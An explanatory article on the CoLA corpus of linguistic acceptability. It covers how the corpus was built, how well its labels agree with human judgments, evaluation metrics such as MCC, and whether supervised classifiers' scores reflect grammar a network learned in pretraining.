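# CoLA and supervised acceptability classifiers: what high scores say about a neural model's knowledge of grammar

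## Acceptability judgments and the ways to get them from a neural network

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, or CoLA, is a collection of 10,657 English sentences from linguistics publications, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman introduced it in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) to test whether neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, have acquired the grammar of English. Researchers train a network on several thousand of the sentences and their labels, then score its answers on sentences it has not seen. Whether a high score shows that the network knows grammar depends on what an acceptability judgment is and how the researchers got one from the network.

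### What the star means

Linguists who study syntax work largely with invented sentences. They write a sentence, ask whether it is a possible sentence for a native speaker, and put a star in front of it if the answer is no. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman give this pair:

- What did Betsy paint a picture of?
- \*What was a picture of painted by Betsy?

Both sentences ask what Betsy's picture shows, but the second is unacceptable because of where "what" comes from. In the first sentence, it comes from inside the object of the verb (Betsy painted a picture of something). In the second, it comes from inside the subject, and English does not let a question word leave a subject of that kind. Linguists call phrases that question words cannot leave "islands". Speakers can tell the two sentences apart without any training in grammar.

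Starred sentences matter because ordinary text and speech contain few of them. A sentence missing from a large collection of text may be ungrammatical or just rare, and a speaker's judgment helps to tell which. Noam Chomsky made such judgments central to linguistics in 1957, when he defined an adequate grammar of a language as one that generates all and only the strings its native speakers judge acceptable.

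A sentence is acceptable if speakers judge it to be a possible sentence of their language, and grammatical if it conforms to the rules of that language. Grammaticality is a theoretical property that nobody can observe directly, so linguists infer it, mainly from acceptability judgments. Acceptable sentences are usually grammatical and unacceptable ones ungrammatical, but Leivada and Westergaard (2020) discuss exceptions in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*.

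"More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many speakers until someone asks them what it means. It is ungrammatical because it begins a comparison between two numbers of people, and "I" doesn't supply the second number. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical, but speakers reject it. It uses "dog" as a verb and has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish" (cats that dogs chase love fish). "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" lacks a verb, but people tend to accept it because the stacked clauses are so hard to keep track of that they don't notice the gap. Leivada and Westergaard attribute all three judgments to shortcuts and memory limits in the parser, the mental process that works out a sentence's structure as the words arrive.

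A CoLA score measures how well a network's answers match human acceptability judgments. Showing that the network has the rules of English takes a further argument, because something other than those rules could give the same answers on the sentences tested.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and frozen encoders

A language model is a network that gives a probability to any string of words. The common kind reads from left to right and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of the whole string, its string probability, is the product of these:

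P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". During training, the model processes a large amount of text. After each stretch, a procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The text doesn't need to be labeled because it already contains the right answers. Researchers call this stage pretraining when they plan to use the network for another task afterwards. BERT, a network that Google released in 2018, learned from a variant of this task, filling in words hidden anywhere in the sentence.

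To make its prediction, the network turns the text into long lists of numbers, called its internal states. A pretrained network used for these lists rather than for its predictions is called an encoder. The encoder converts a sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier takes that list as input and returns a yes or a no.

Researchers can train that classifier in two ways. They can freeze the encoder, leaving its weights as pretraining set them, and train only the small classifier on top, as Warstadt, Singh and Bowman did with their best model. Or they can fine-tune, so that the labelled examples also change the encoder's weights. Warstadt and Bowman (2019) explain in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* that freezing was the usual practice in earlier work, while BERT and its contemporary GPT came with fine-tuning as the standard recipe. The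 choice matters for what a score can show, because the labels cannot add anything to the numbers a frozen encoder produces, whereas a fine-tuned encoder is no longer quite the one that came out of pretraining.

### Four routes to a judgment

The CoLA approach is to train a classifier on sentences labeled acceptable or unacceptable. The encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, an added layer reduces that list to a single score between 0 and 1, and training raises the score for acceptable sentences and lowers it for unacceptable ones. At test time the classifier accepts any sentence that scores above a cut-off, normally 0.5. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman chose this format because it matches a linguist's judgment, a yes or no on one sentence by itself. Treating the classifier's test performance as a measure of the encoder's prior knowledge of grammar requires assuming that the network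 learned the task from the labels but little English. Warstadt and Bowman caution that when a classifier does badly on some construction, the weakness may lie in the encoder, the training data or the classifier.

A language model already assigns probabilities to sentences, so researchers can compare these instead of training a classifier. They use minimal pairs, each made up of an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ in one small respect, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "\*The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher string probability. This is a zero-shot evaluation, meaning that the model is not trained on labelled examples of the task. Researchers use the right answers only to score the test.

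Comparing the probabilities of a minimal pair is a fair test of grammar only if the two sentences are matched on everything else that affects probability, including length, word frequency and how likely anyone is to want to say such a thing. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a poorly matched pair: "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "\*He went to the store herself". A model might well assign a higher probability to the second because "he" is far more common than "Cordelia", and that would tell us little about whether the model has learned how reflexive pronouns work.

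Even a well-made pair shows only which sentence the model ranks higher, not whether it would classify either as acceptable. To judge a single sentence by its probability, researchers have to correct for factors like length and word frequency and then choose a cut-off. If they use labelled sentences to choose it, the method depends on labels again, though much less than training a classifier does. With a network like BERT, researchers can also compare a pair by masking the word that differs and checking which candidate gets the higher probability. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) describes another variant, which places each sentence inside a template about grammaticality and compares the probabilities of the two complete strings.

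The third way is to ask the model directly. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, ask questions such as "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" and instruct the model to reply Yes or No. They then compare the probabilities of those two replies. Others read the answer the model writes out. This method also needs no labelled training examples, and it works on commercial models whose owners do not disclose string probabilities. It also looks the most like how linguists collect judgments from people.

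But asking the model assumes more than the other routes do. The model has to understand the question, know what "grammatical" or "a good sentence" means, and report correctly on a distinction it may or may not draw. Hu and Levy call this a metalinguistic judgment, meaning a judgment about language rather than a use of it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". The omission would not change the model's knowledge of sentence structure, but the model could not answer the question. A wrong answer may therefore come from poor knowledge of grammar or from trouble with the question, and trouble with the question is a real possibility for a small model that wasn't trained to answer questions.

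The last method uses the model's internal states instead of its outputs. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes training a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a network's representations. For acceptability, the researcher runs sentences through a frozen network, records the internal state at the last token as a list of numbers, and trains a linear probe on these lists. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and accepts the sentence if the total is above a cut-off. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, use a simpler version. They average the states of the grammatical sentences and subtract the average for the ungrammatical ones, which gives a direction. A new sentence counts as grammatical if its state, once centred, points in that direction.

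Probes need labels, but the labels need not come from linguists. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, make bad sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words in ordinary text. Probes are kept simple on the assumption that a simple probe can only find a distinction the network already represents. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a larger probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its score reflects the probe as much as the network. As a check, Li and Kim fit the same probe to the same sentences with shuffled labels and measure how much better the real probe does. Even a probe that passes such checks shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it to produce text.

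The first and last routes overlap, because a small classifier on a frozen encoder is a kind of probe. Warstadt and Bowman describe acceptability classification as a probing task. A test that uses minimal pairs may also still depend on acceptability labels. In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) score pairs in three ways. Two use a classifier trained on acceptability labels, and the third, the hidden-word test, relies only on BERT's pretraining. Two studies that report results on minimal pairs can therefore be measuring rather different things.

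### The measures

Researchers who use CoLA usually report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the predicted and true labels. They use it because accuracy, the share of sentences a classifier gets right, is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, and about seven in ten CoLA sentences are acceptable. MCC is calculated from four counts: true acceptances (TA), true rejections (TR), false acceptances (FA) and false rejections (FR).

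MCC = (TA × TR − FA × FR) / √[(TA + FA)(TA + FR)(TR + FA)(TR + FR)]

It runs from −1, where every answer is wrong, to 1, where every answer is right, and unrelated labels give 0 on average. Suppose that 705 of 1,000 test sentences are acceptable, and compare a model that accepts everything with one that discriminates:

| | Accepts everything | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| True acceptances | 705 | 650 |
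| False rejections | 0 | 55 |
| False acceptances | 295 | 130 |
| True rejections | 0 | 165 |
| Accuracy | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| MCC | 0 | 0.53 |

For the second model, the numerator is 650 × 165 − 130 × 55 = 100,100 and the denominator is about 188,900, so the MCC is 0.53. For the first model, the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, show that the value approaches 0 if the empty cells are replaced with a tiny number that shrinks toward zero, and 0 is the conventional value. The first model gives every sentence the same label and the second catches more than half of the bad sentences, yet their accuracy differs by only eleven points. MCC makes the gap much easier to see.

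Pair accuracy is the share of minimal pairs in which the acceptable sentence gets the higher score. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with ties counting half. With 705 acceptable and 295 unacceptable sentences, AUC covers 207,975 comparisons, nearly all of them between unrelated sentences. Guessing gives 50% on pair accuracy and 0.5 on AUC. Neither measure needs a cut-off, so both suit string probabilities, where Wang and colleagues note that a cut-off is hard to choose.

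These numbers are not interchangeable, and a made-up case with four sentences shows how far apart they can be. Say a model gives them these scores:

| | Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pair 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The acceptable sentence scores higher in both pairs, so pair accuracy is 100%. Across pairs, the acceptable sentence with 0.4 scores below the unacceptable one with 0.7, so only three of the four possible comparisons are correct and AUC is 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model accepts both sentences of the first pair and rejects both of the second, so its MCC is 0. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises the same model's MCC to 0.58. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, explain that MCC describes a classifier at one cut-off, while AUC takes in every possible cut-off. The scales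 also differ, because a score of 0.5 indicates guessing on AUC but real discrimination on MCC.

### What the labels might have taught

When a pretrained network is trained on CoLA's sentences and then scores high on the test, the score alone can't be used to determine how much the network knew before it saw the labels. It may already have been able to tell good sentences from bad, and have learned from the labels only which of its many distinctions the researchers wanted. Or it may have learned a fair part of the distinction from the labels themselves, which come from linguists who chose the examples to illustrate the rules. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) say in *BLiMP* that supervised training makes it impossible to separate what the encoder knows from what the classifier learned from acceptability data.

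## How CoLA was built and how far people agree with its labels

Warstadt and colleagues took CoLA's sentences from 23 linguistics publications. Wherever they could, they based the labels on the asterisks those publications use to mark unacceptable sentences. About 70.5% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable.

Six syntax textbooks supply almost exactly half of the sentences. The largest source is an undergraduate textbook by Jong-Bok Kim and Peter Sells, with 1,965 sentences. Beth Levin's reference book on the properties of thousands of English verbs is second with 1,459, and John Ross's 1967 dissertation on islands is third with 1,029. Most of the other sources are papers on one construction, such as comparatives or the passive, and the smallest source supplies 66 sentences. The sentences vary a lot in difficulty. The training set includes "They can sing" and "\*many evidence was provided",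 as well as "\*Usually, any lion is majestic", which takes more thought to judge.

### Which bad sentences went in

Linguists star sentences for many reasons, and not all of those reasons suit a classifier that sees one sentence at a time. Warstadt and colleagues kept sentences with a wrong word form ("\*Maryann should leaving"), sentences with a faulty structure ("\*What did Bill buy potatoes and?") and sentences in which a verb clashes in meaning with the phrases around it ("\*Kim persuaded it to rain"). They went through the examples by hand and removed four other kinds:

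- Pragmatic anomalies, such as "\*Bill fell off the ladder in an hour". A reader can make sense of this by imagining an odd enough situation, and telling odd situations from ordinary ones takes knowledge of the world, not of grammar.
- Unavailable meanings, such as "\*He loves John" where "he" is supposed to be John. The sentence is fine if someone else loves John, and there is no simple way to make a classifier consider only the bad reading.
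- Breaches of prescriptive rules, such as "Prepositions are good to end sentences with". People learn these rules from explicit teaching, so linguists don't count them as part of a native speaker's grammar.
- Nonce words, as in "\*This train is arrivable". The networks of the time typically had a fixed list of words, and a word that doesn't exist would not be on it.

Warstadt and colleagues also had to turn the linguists' notation into yes-or-no labels. Fewer than 3% of the examples had an intermediate mark. They dropped sentences marked "?" or "#" and counted "??" and "\*?" as unacceptable. Where a linguist had combined two examples, as in "Betsy buttered (\*at) the toast", they wrote out both, labeling "Betsy buttered the toast" acceptable and "Betsy buttered at the toast" unacceptable.

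The builders also changed some of the wording. They replaced any word that was not among the 100,000 most frequent in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. "That new handle unscrews easily" became "That new handle detaches easily", which uses a verb that allows the same pattern. They completed fragments too, so "\*The Bill's book" became "\*The Bill's book has a red cover". Some of CoLA's sentences are therefore not quite the ones that the linguists judged. The original marks are easier to check than the original wording, because the public files described in *The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) keep each author's mark in its own column. Anyone who doesn't want to treat "??" as a star can remove those sentences.

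### Familiar and unfamiliar publications

CoLA comes in five parts:

| Part | Sentences | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,551 | 17 |
| In-domain development | 527 | The same 17 |
| In-domain test | 530 | The same 17 |
| Out-of-domain development | 516 | Six others |
| Out-of-domain test | 533 | The same six others |

Researchers use the development sentences to compare versions of a model and study its errors. The labels of the 1,063 test sentences are not public, so researchers submit their model's answers to a website that scores them.

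The in-domain and out-of-domain test sets distinguish two ways training can go wrong. A network that has merely memorized its training sentences will do badly on both, while one that has learned the style of the 17 in-domain publications, or the constructions they happen to discuss, will do well in-domain and worse out-of-domain. The six held-out publications are a general textbook, which supplies 460 of the 1,049 held-out sentences, and five papers on narrower topics such as relative clauses and the passive.

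In-domain scores also need some care because linguists' examples come in contrasting sets. Warstadt and colleagues don't describe any step that keeps a set together when they split the sentences from the 17 publications, so a network may well be trained on one sentence from a set and tested on another. The out-of-domain sentences largely avoid this problem.

### A corpus of contrasts

CoLA takes its sentences from linguistics publications, which usually give only a few examples of each important fact about a construction. The constructions linguists argue about therefore appear far more often in CoLA than in ordinary text. To measure the mix, a trained linguist who co-authored CoLA marked the constructions in all 1,043 development sentences. The average sentence belongs to 3.22 of the 15 broad classes of construction.

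The corpus is richest in what Warstadt and colleagues call argument alternations, which concern the phrases a verb combines with. An example is "Martha carved the baby a toy out of wood", since "carve" doesn't normally need a phrase for the person who benefits. Warstadt and Bowman put 421 of the development sentences, just over 40%, in this broad class, which includes passives, verbs with an added or missing argument, and any verb with three or more arguments. Some of these sentences come from Levin's book, which is about alternations. Only 87 development sentences are "simple", with an ordinary subject and verb and no modifiers, and only 22 involve islands or something close to them.

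The development set contains 62 sentences with a wrong inflection or a failure of agreement, such as "\*Us love they". These make up about 6% of the set and roughly a fifth of its unacceptable sentences. Almost every English sentence in the present tense has a verb that must match its subject, so a network that learns from ordinary text is trained on many examples of agreement, but perhaps very few that bear on whether one can "butter at" something. CoLA, by contrast, has many examples of the second kind and few of the first, so a network could be poor at spotting agreement errors and lose little on its overall score.

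It's hard to say what a fairer mix would be because, as Warstadt and colleagues point out, linguists have no agreed list of key phenomena. Even with such a list, corpus builders would have to choose whether to represent each phenomenon equally, in proportion to its frequency in text, or in proportion to the number of contrasts linguists have found in it. Warstadt and colleagues assume that CoLA leans toward the last. The choice of publications also affects the mix. Questions inside larger sentences and omitted phrases often occur together in the development set, and Warstadt and Bowman trace this largely to a single paper on sentences like "I saw someone, but I don't know who".

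### Do other speakers give the same answers?

Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, to judge 200 development sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, one at a time. Half the sentences were in-domain and half were out-of-domain. On average, a student agreed with CoLA's labels on 86.1% of the sentences, for a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.697. The majority vote of the five agreed with CoLA on 87%, for an MCC of 0.713.

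The students agreed with one another more than they agreed with CoLA. On average, a student matched the majority vote on 93% of sentences (MCC 0.852), though this agreement is somewhat inflated because each student's own vote counts toward the majority. Still, the students often sided together against CoLA's label, which would be unlikely if their disagreements with it were mostly careless slips.

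The 13% is only a rough estimate. Warstadt and colleagues also report the majority's accuracy separately for the two halves of the sample, as 87% in-domain and 91% out-of-domain, and these average 89%, which would put the share of contradicted labels at 11%. Warstadt and Bowman later give the majority's MCC as 0.761 instead of 0.713, which fits the higher accuracy better. On top of that, a sample of 200 sentences has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Anyone who compares a model with "human performance" on CoLA has to say which of these figures they mean:

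| Who judged | Sentences | How the score was computed | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five PhD students | 200, development | Average student | 0.697 |
| Five PhD students | 200, development | Best student | 0.726 |
| Five PhD students | 200, development | Majority vote, Warstadt and colleagues | 0.713 |
| Five PhD students | 200, development | Majority vote, Warstadt and Bowman | 0.761 |
| Five PhD students | In-domain half | Majority vote | 0.695 |
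| Five PhD students | Out-of-domain half | Majority vote | 0.815 |
| Five crowdworkers per sentence | 500, test | Majority vote | 0.664 |

The last row comes from Nangia and Bowman (2019). *Human vs. Muppet* provides a human baseline for GLUE, a set of nine language tests that includes CoLA. Nangia and Bowman hired people online without requiring any background in linguistics. The workers read brief instructions and practiced on 20 labeled examples, and anyone who got fewer than 65% right could not continue. This requirement was easy to meet on CoLA, since answering "acceptable" every time would usually be enough. The workers' MCC was 0.664, compared with 0.713 for the PhD students, and Nangia and Bowman think the students' expertise explains the gap. On the sentences where all five workers gave the same answer, their MCC rose to 0.836, which still means that some labels contradict the unanimous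 opinion of five people.

Some of the disagreement comes from errors in extracting sentences from the publications' PDF files. The software sometimes garbled a sentence or lost its star, which Warstadt and colleagues estimate affected 1–2% of sentences. They attribute the other eleven percentage points to missing context or to real differences between the author's dialect and the student's.

The gap between acceptability and grammaticality probably also contributes to the disagreement. Warstadt and Bowman list "The horse raced past the barn fell" among the acceptable development sentences. It is grammatical and means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell, but most readers reject it at first. CoLA's label for such a sentence reflects a linguist's analysis, which may differ from a student's first impression.

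Warstadt and colleagues treat the students' majority vote as a rough upper bound on what a machine could score. That bound would hold for a network that judged sentences as those students do, but a classifier trained on 8,551 of the labels can also learn how linguists tend to mark sentences, including habits that ordinary speakers don't share. Nangia and Bowman suspect something similar on two other GLUE tasks, where BERT beat their workers after training on many more labeled examples than the workers saw. A classifier could therefore outscore the students without having a better command of English.

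### The dispute over linguists' judgments

Most of CoLA's labels come from the informal method linguists have long used, in which an author judges a sentence and perhaps asks a few colleagues. Gibson and Fedorenko (2010), in *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research*, argued that nobody should trust data collected this way. A judgment on one sentence may depend on its particular words rather than its structure. Worse, in their view, researchers tend to explain away judgments that don't fit their theory, and colleagues who know the theory may use it to decide hard cases or give the answer they sense the researcher wants.

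Gibson and Fedorenko's example is the claim that "What did who buy where?" sounds better than "What did who buy?". Linguists have proposed several theories to explain this difference, but experiments with ordinary speakers did not find it. Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff, whose paper on comparatives is one of CoLA's sources, wrote a reply that was printed with the letter. They accepted that judgments are open to bias, but objected that the experiment lacked a necessary control and that linguistics could not progress if every judgment needed a formal experiment.

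Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, measured how often the informal method gives wrong results by testing all 469 data points from David Adger's textbook on 440 people with no stake in the theories. At most 2% of the data points failed to replicate. This result bears directly on CoLA because 948 of its sentences come from Adger's book.

Textbook examples have survived years of discussion, so newer claims from journals are a harder test. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, drew 150 contrasts at random from ten years of the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Each contrast paired a sentence type marked with a star or question mark with a better counterpart. They wrote eight sentences of each type, so that no result would depend on particular words, and had 936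 people judge them in three tasks. They estimate that the informal and formal results agree 95% of the time, with a margin of error of just over five points. FORRT's entry for the study in an online atlas of replications lists a successful replication by Mahowald and colleagues in 2016, who also found that the differences within pairs range from very large to nonexistent.

These results are reassuring for linguists who argue from contrasts, but CoLA labels each sentence on its own. Warstadt and colleagues defend this by arguing that linguists generally design their examples to be clearly good or clearly bad. But Sprouse and colleagues quote a paper in which Željko Bošković and Howard Lasnik describe their judgments as relative, not absolute. If a star only means "worse than the sentence next to it", the starred sentence may still be fairly good, and its unstarred neighbor may be fairly bad.

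Sprouse and colleagues also checked single sentences. Even with the rating cut-off that best separated starred from unstarred sentence types, 9.5% to 9.8% of the types fell on the wrong side. About two thirds of these were sentences that linguists had left unstarred and ordinary people rated low. One was "That John likes Mary Jane didn't believe", which is easy to misparse without hearing the intended intonation. Sprouse and colleagues warn that the rate may be too high, because different authors may draw the line between good and bad in different places. The caveat is fair when judging linguists' reliability, but such differences would still affect CoLA, which pools the marks of 23 publications as though they all used the same line.

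In *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, Juzek and Häussler (2020) found a larger gap. They took 50 starred and 50 unstarred sentences from the same journal, without their counterparts, and asked 111 non-linguists to rate them from 1 to 7. Twenty sentences had average ratings on the unexpected side of the midpoint, or 15 after correcting for differences in how people used the scale. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.457. The researchers had screened out ambiguous and very complex sentences, so those can't explain the result. They see no contradiction with the 95% figure, because most other influences on a judgment stay constant only when sentences are compared in pairs.

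CoLA's 13% lies between these two single-sentence results. The kind of bias that worried Gibson and Fedorenko may explain part of it, but the high replication rates for pairs suggest that the bigger problem is turning marks that linguists made to compare sentences into separate yes-or-no labels.

*The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)* (Juzek, 2025) compares grammaticality labels from the linguistics literature with acceptability ratings from ordinary speakers. It finds that the two agree in about 83% of cases and that in-between sentences are common. Machine-learning models predicted the speakers' ratings considerably better than they predicted the labels. CoLA scores a network only against linguists' labels, so a network can lose points for giving the answer most speakers would give.

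## What training on CoLA taught the first classifiers

The first networks trained on CoLA, in 2018, scored far below people. Warstadt and colleagues wanted to know how much grammar a network can acquire from roughly the amount of text a person encounters, so they limited most of their models to 100 to 200 million tokens. According to a study they cite, children in affluent families encounter about 45 million by age four. Later networks soon scored higher, but the early experiments still help distinguish between what a network learned from ordinary text and what it learned from CoLA's labels.

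### A classifier built on a language model

With 8,551 training sentences, CoLA is probably too small to teach a network English from scratch. Warstadt and colleagues therefore trained most of their best model on other text and used CoLA's labels only at the end. The model consists mainly of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common kind of network for text at the time. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time, updating a list of numbers that carries information about the words so far.

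They built the model in four steps:

1. They trained an LSTM language model on the British National Corpus, about 100 million words, to predict each word from the words before it.
2. They used this language model to turn words into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A word's vector is a weighted sum of the language model's internal states at that word, so it also reflects the preceding words. "Book" gets one vector in "read the book" and another in "they book a table". Warstadt and colleagues call these vectors "ELMo-style", after a system published in 2018.
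3. They trained an encoder on these vectors to tell real sentences from fake ones.
4. They froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on CoLA, with the encoder's output as its input.

The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM. One LSTM reads the sentence from left to right, another reads it from right to left, and the encoder joins their two lists of numbers at each word. It then takes the largest value at each position in the joined lists across all the words, which gives one list of the same length for any sentence.

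The real sentences came from the British National Corpus, and Warstadt and colleagues made an equal number of fakes. They sampled some from the language model, such as "either excessive tenure does not threaten a value to death". They made others by shuffling some of the words in a real sentence, producing examples like "what happened in to the empire early the traditional roman portrait?" Anyone can make any number of these without knowing English grammar. Warstadt and colleagues expected that many of the features that help spot fakes would also help spot unacceptable sentences.

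They also trained several variants for comparison. Some use fixed word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. These vectors come either from the researchers' own language model or from GloVe, a ready-made set trained on far more text than any child hears. One variant has an encoder trained only on CoLA. The simplest model, a "bag of words", adds up the vectors of a sentence's words and so ignores their order.

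### A rival that learns only a cut-off

The language model from the first step can also judge sentences without any classifier. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) had tested many ways to turn a language model's probabilities into acceptability scores, and Warstadt and colleagues chose one called Word LogProb Min-1. It gives a sentence the score of its worst word:

Word LP Min-1(s) = min { − log p_LM(w) / log p_u(w) : w in s }

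Here p_LM(w) is the probability the language model gives the word w in its context, and p_u(w) is the word's unigram probability, its overall frequency in text. Suppose "has" makes up one word in 100, but the model gives it only a one in 10,000 chance after "My friends". The base-10 logarithms are −4 and −2, so the word scores −2. A word scores −1, however rare it is, if the context doesn't change its probability, and between −1 and 0 if the context makes it more likely. Dividing by the unigram term keeps a sentence from scoring low just because it contains an unusual noun.

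The measure is based on the idea that a grammatical error often shows up as one very surprising word. That suits linguists' examples, which are short and tend to go wrong in one place. Lau and colleagues found it to be one of the best measures on 133 sentences from Adger's textbook, but one of the worst on longer sentences that they had damaged by machine-translating them into another language and back.

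Warstadt and colleagues used a cut-off to turn these scores into yes-or-no judgments. They chose the cut-off that worked best on nine tenths of the test sentences, used it to judge the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had judged every sentence. The language model's judgments therefore depend on some CoLA labels, but only for setting the cut-off.

### The scores

Training results vary with the random starting weights, so Warstadt and colleagues trained many versions of each network and reported the best run:

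| Model | What it learned from CoLA's labels | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | The classifier | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| LSTM language model, Min-1 | A cut-off | 0.253 | 0.238 |
| 4-gram model, Min-1 | A cut-off | 0.000 | 0.042 |
| 3-gram model, Min-1 | A cut-off | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| 2-gram model, Min-1 | A cut-off | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Real/fake classifier, fixed vectors | Nothing | 0.196 | 0.180 |
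| Real/fake classifier, GloVe | Nothing | 0.302 | 0.063 |
| Real/fake classifier, ELMo-style | Nothing | 0.265 | 0.177 |
| Encoder trained only on CoLA, ELMo-style | The encoder and the classifier | 0.278 | 0.155 |
| Frozen real/fake encoder, fixed vectors | The classifier | 0.261 | 0.186 |
| Frozen real/fake encoder, GloVe | The classifier | 0.300 | 0.135 |
| Frozen real/fake encoder, ELMo-style | The classifier | 0.341 | 0.281 |

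The same model scores highest on both test sets, but far below the PhD students' majority vote, which reached 0.695 in-domain and 0.815 out-of-domain. The bag-of-words model is barely better than guessing. Most of the other networks do much better, so they must be using word order.

All three n-gram models, which predict each word from the n − 1 words before it, score lower than the LSTM. Lau and colleagues had found the same ranking on their English translated sentences. On Adger's examples, however, the n-gram models did best, and the Min-1 scores from a recurrent network (the family that LSTMs belong to) barely correlated with people's ratings.

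The classifier beats the LSTM language model by 0.088 MCC in-domain and 0.043 out-of-domain. Each test set has only about 530 sentences, so each MCC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, and the smaller lead could be chance. The language model does about equally well on both sets, as expected of a method that uses the labels only to set a cut-off.

### The case for an inflated score

The worry that training on CoLA inflates the score can be set out like this:

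1. CoLA's in-domain test sentences come from the same publications as its training sentences, and probably in many cases from the same sets of contrasting examples.
2. The labels on the training sentences teach the classifier some of those contrasts.
3. The classifier therefore gets some test sentences right because of the labels and not because of what the network learned in pretraining.
4. So the score overstates what pretraining gave the network, and it also overstates how well the classifier would do on other sentences.

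If the classifier learned from the labels a rule that holds throughout English, its score would overstate what it learned in pretraining, but it would still do well on new sentences. If it learned only patterns particular to the 17 source publications, the score would also overstate how well it judges new sentences.

### How much familiar publications help

The out-of-domain test set shares some topics with the training set, though no publications. Its largest source is a syntax textbook, and five of the 17 training sources are also syntax textbooks, so the out-of-domain score may still benefit from some overlap.

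One held-out set might also just be unusually hard. Warstadt and colleagues checked this by dividing the 23 publications in five other ways, choosing the held-out ones at random. For each split they trained 20 classifiers on their best frozen encoder and averaged the scores:

| Held-out publications | Held-out sentences | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain MCC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: a textbook and five papers | 1,049 | 0.348 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
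| A handbook and a paper on comparatives | 1,139 | 0.357 | 0.195 | 0.162 |
| Six papers | 853 | 0.319 | 0.188 | 0.131 |
| Adger's textbook and two papers | 1,237 | 0.333 | 0.284 | 0.049 |
| A textbook and two papers | 789 | 0.243 | 0.267 | −0.024 |
| A textbook, a handbook and a paper | 1,539 | 0.349 | 0.285 | 0.064 |

Across the six splits, the classifiers average 0.325 on familiar publications and 0.240 on new ones, so they lose about a quarter of their score. They score higher on new publications in only one split, mostly because their score on familiar ones is unusually low there. The researchers drew the five new splits at random, so differences in difficulty should roughly even out over enough of them. The advantage on familiar publications therefore looks real, though six splits are too few to measure it precisely. On the original split, the gap is about twice as large for the average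 run (0.125) as for the best run in the main results (0.060), so those results make the classifier look better at transfer than it usually was.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the trained models specialized somewhat in the phenomena of the training set. That is probably right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three real/fake classifiers, which never trained on CoLA, also do clearly worse out-of-domain. The GloVe version falls from 0.302 to 0.063. Something about the original out-of-domain sentences must be hard for these networks, even though the students agreed with the labels more often on those sentences than on the others.

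### What the labels add

The real/fake classifiers also provide an estimate of what the labels added. With ELMo-style vectors, training on CoLA raised the MCC from 0.265 to 0.341 in-domain and from 0.177 to 0.281 out-of-domain. Averaged over the three kinds of vectors, the gain was 0.046 in-domain and 0.061 out-of-domain. The smaller in-domain gain suggests that what the classifiers learned from the labels was not mainly the contrasts in the training publications.

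This comparison is rough. The gains are small next to the margin of error, and the classifiers trained on CoLA had an extra layer. They could also learn a suitable cut-off, whereas the real/fake classifiers had to use the one they had learned for telling real text from fakes. Some of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with grammar.

Warstadt and colleagues have a different argument against inflation. They trained classifiers on random samples of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 CoLA sentences and on the full set, then tested them on all the development sentences. They found that classifiers could learn much of what CoLA taught them from as few as 300 sentences, of which fewer than 100 are unacceptable. Nobody could work out the grammar of English from 300 labeled sentences. They infer that the labels mostly taught the classifiers to use grammatical knowledge already in the encoder.

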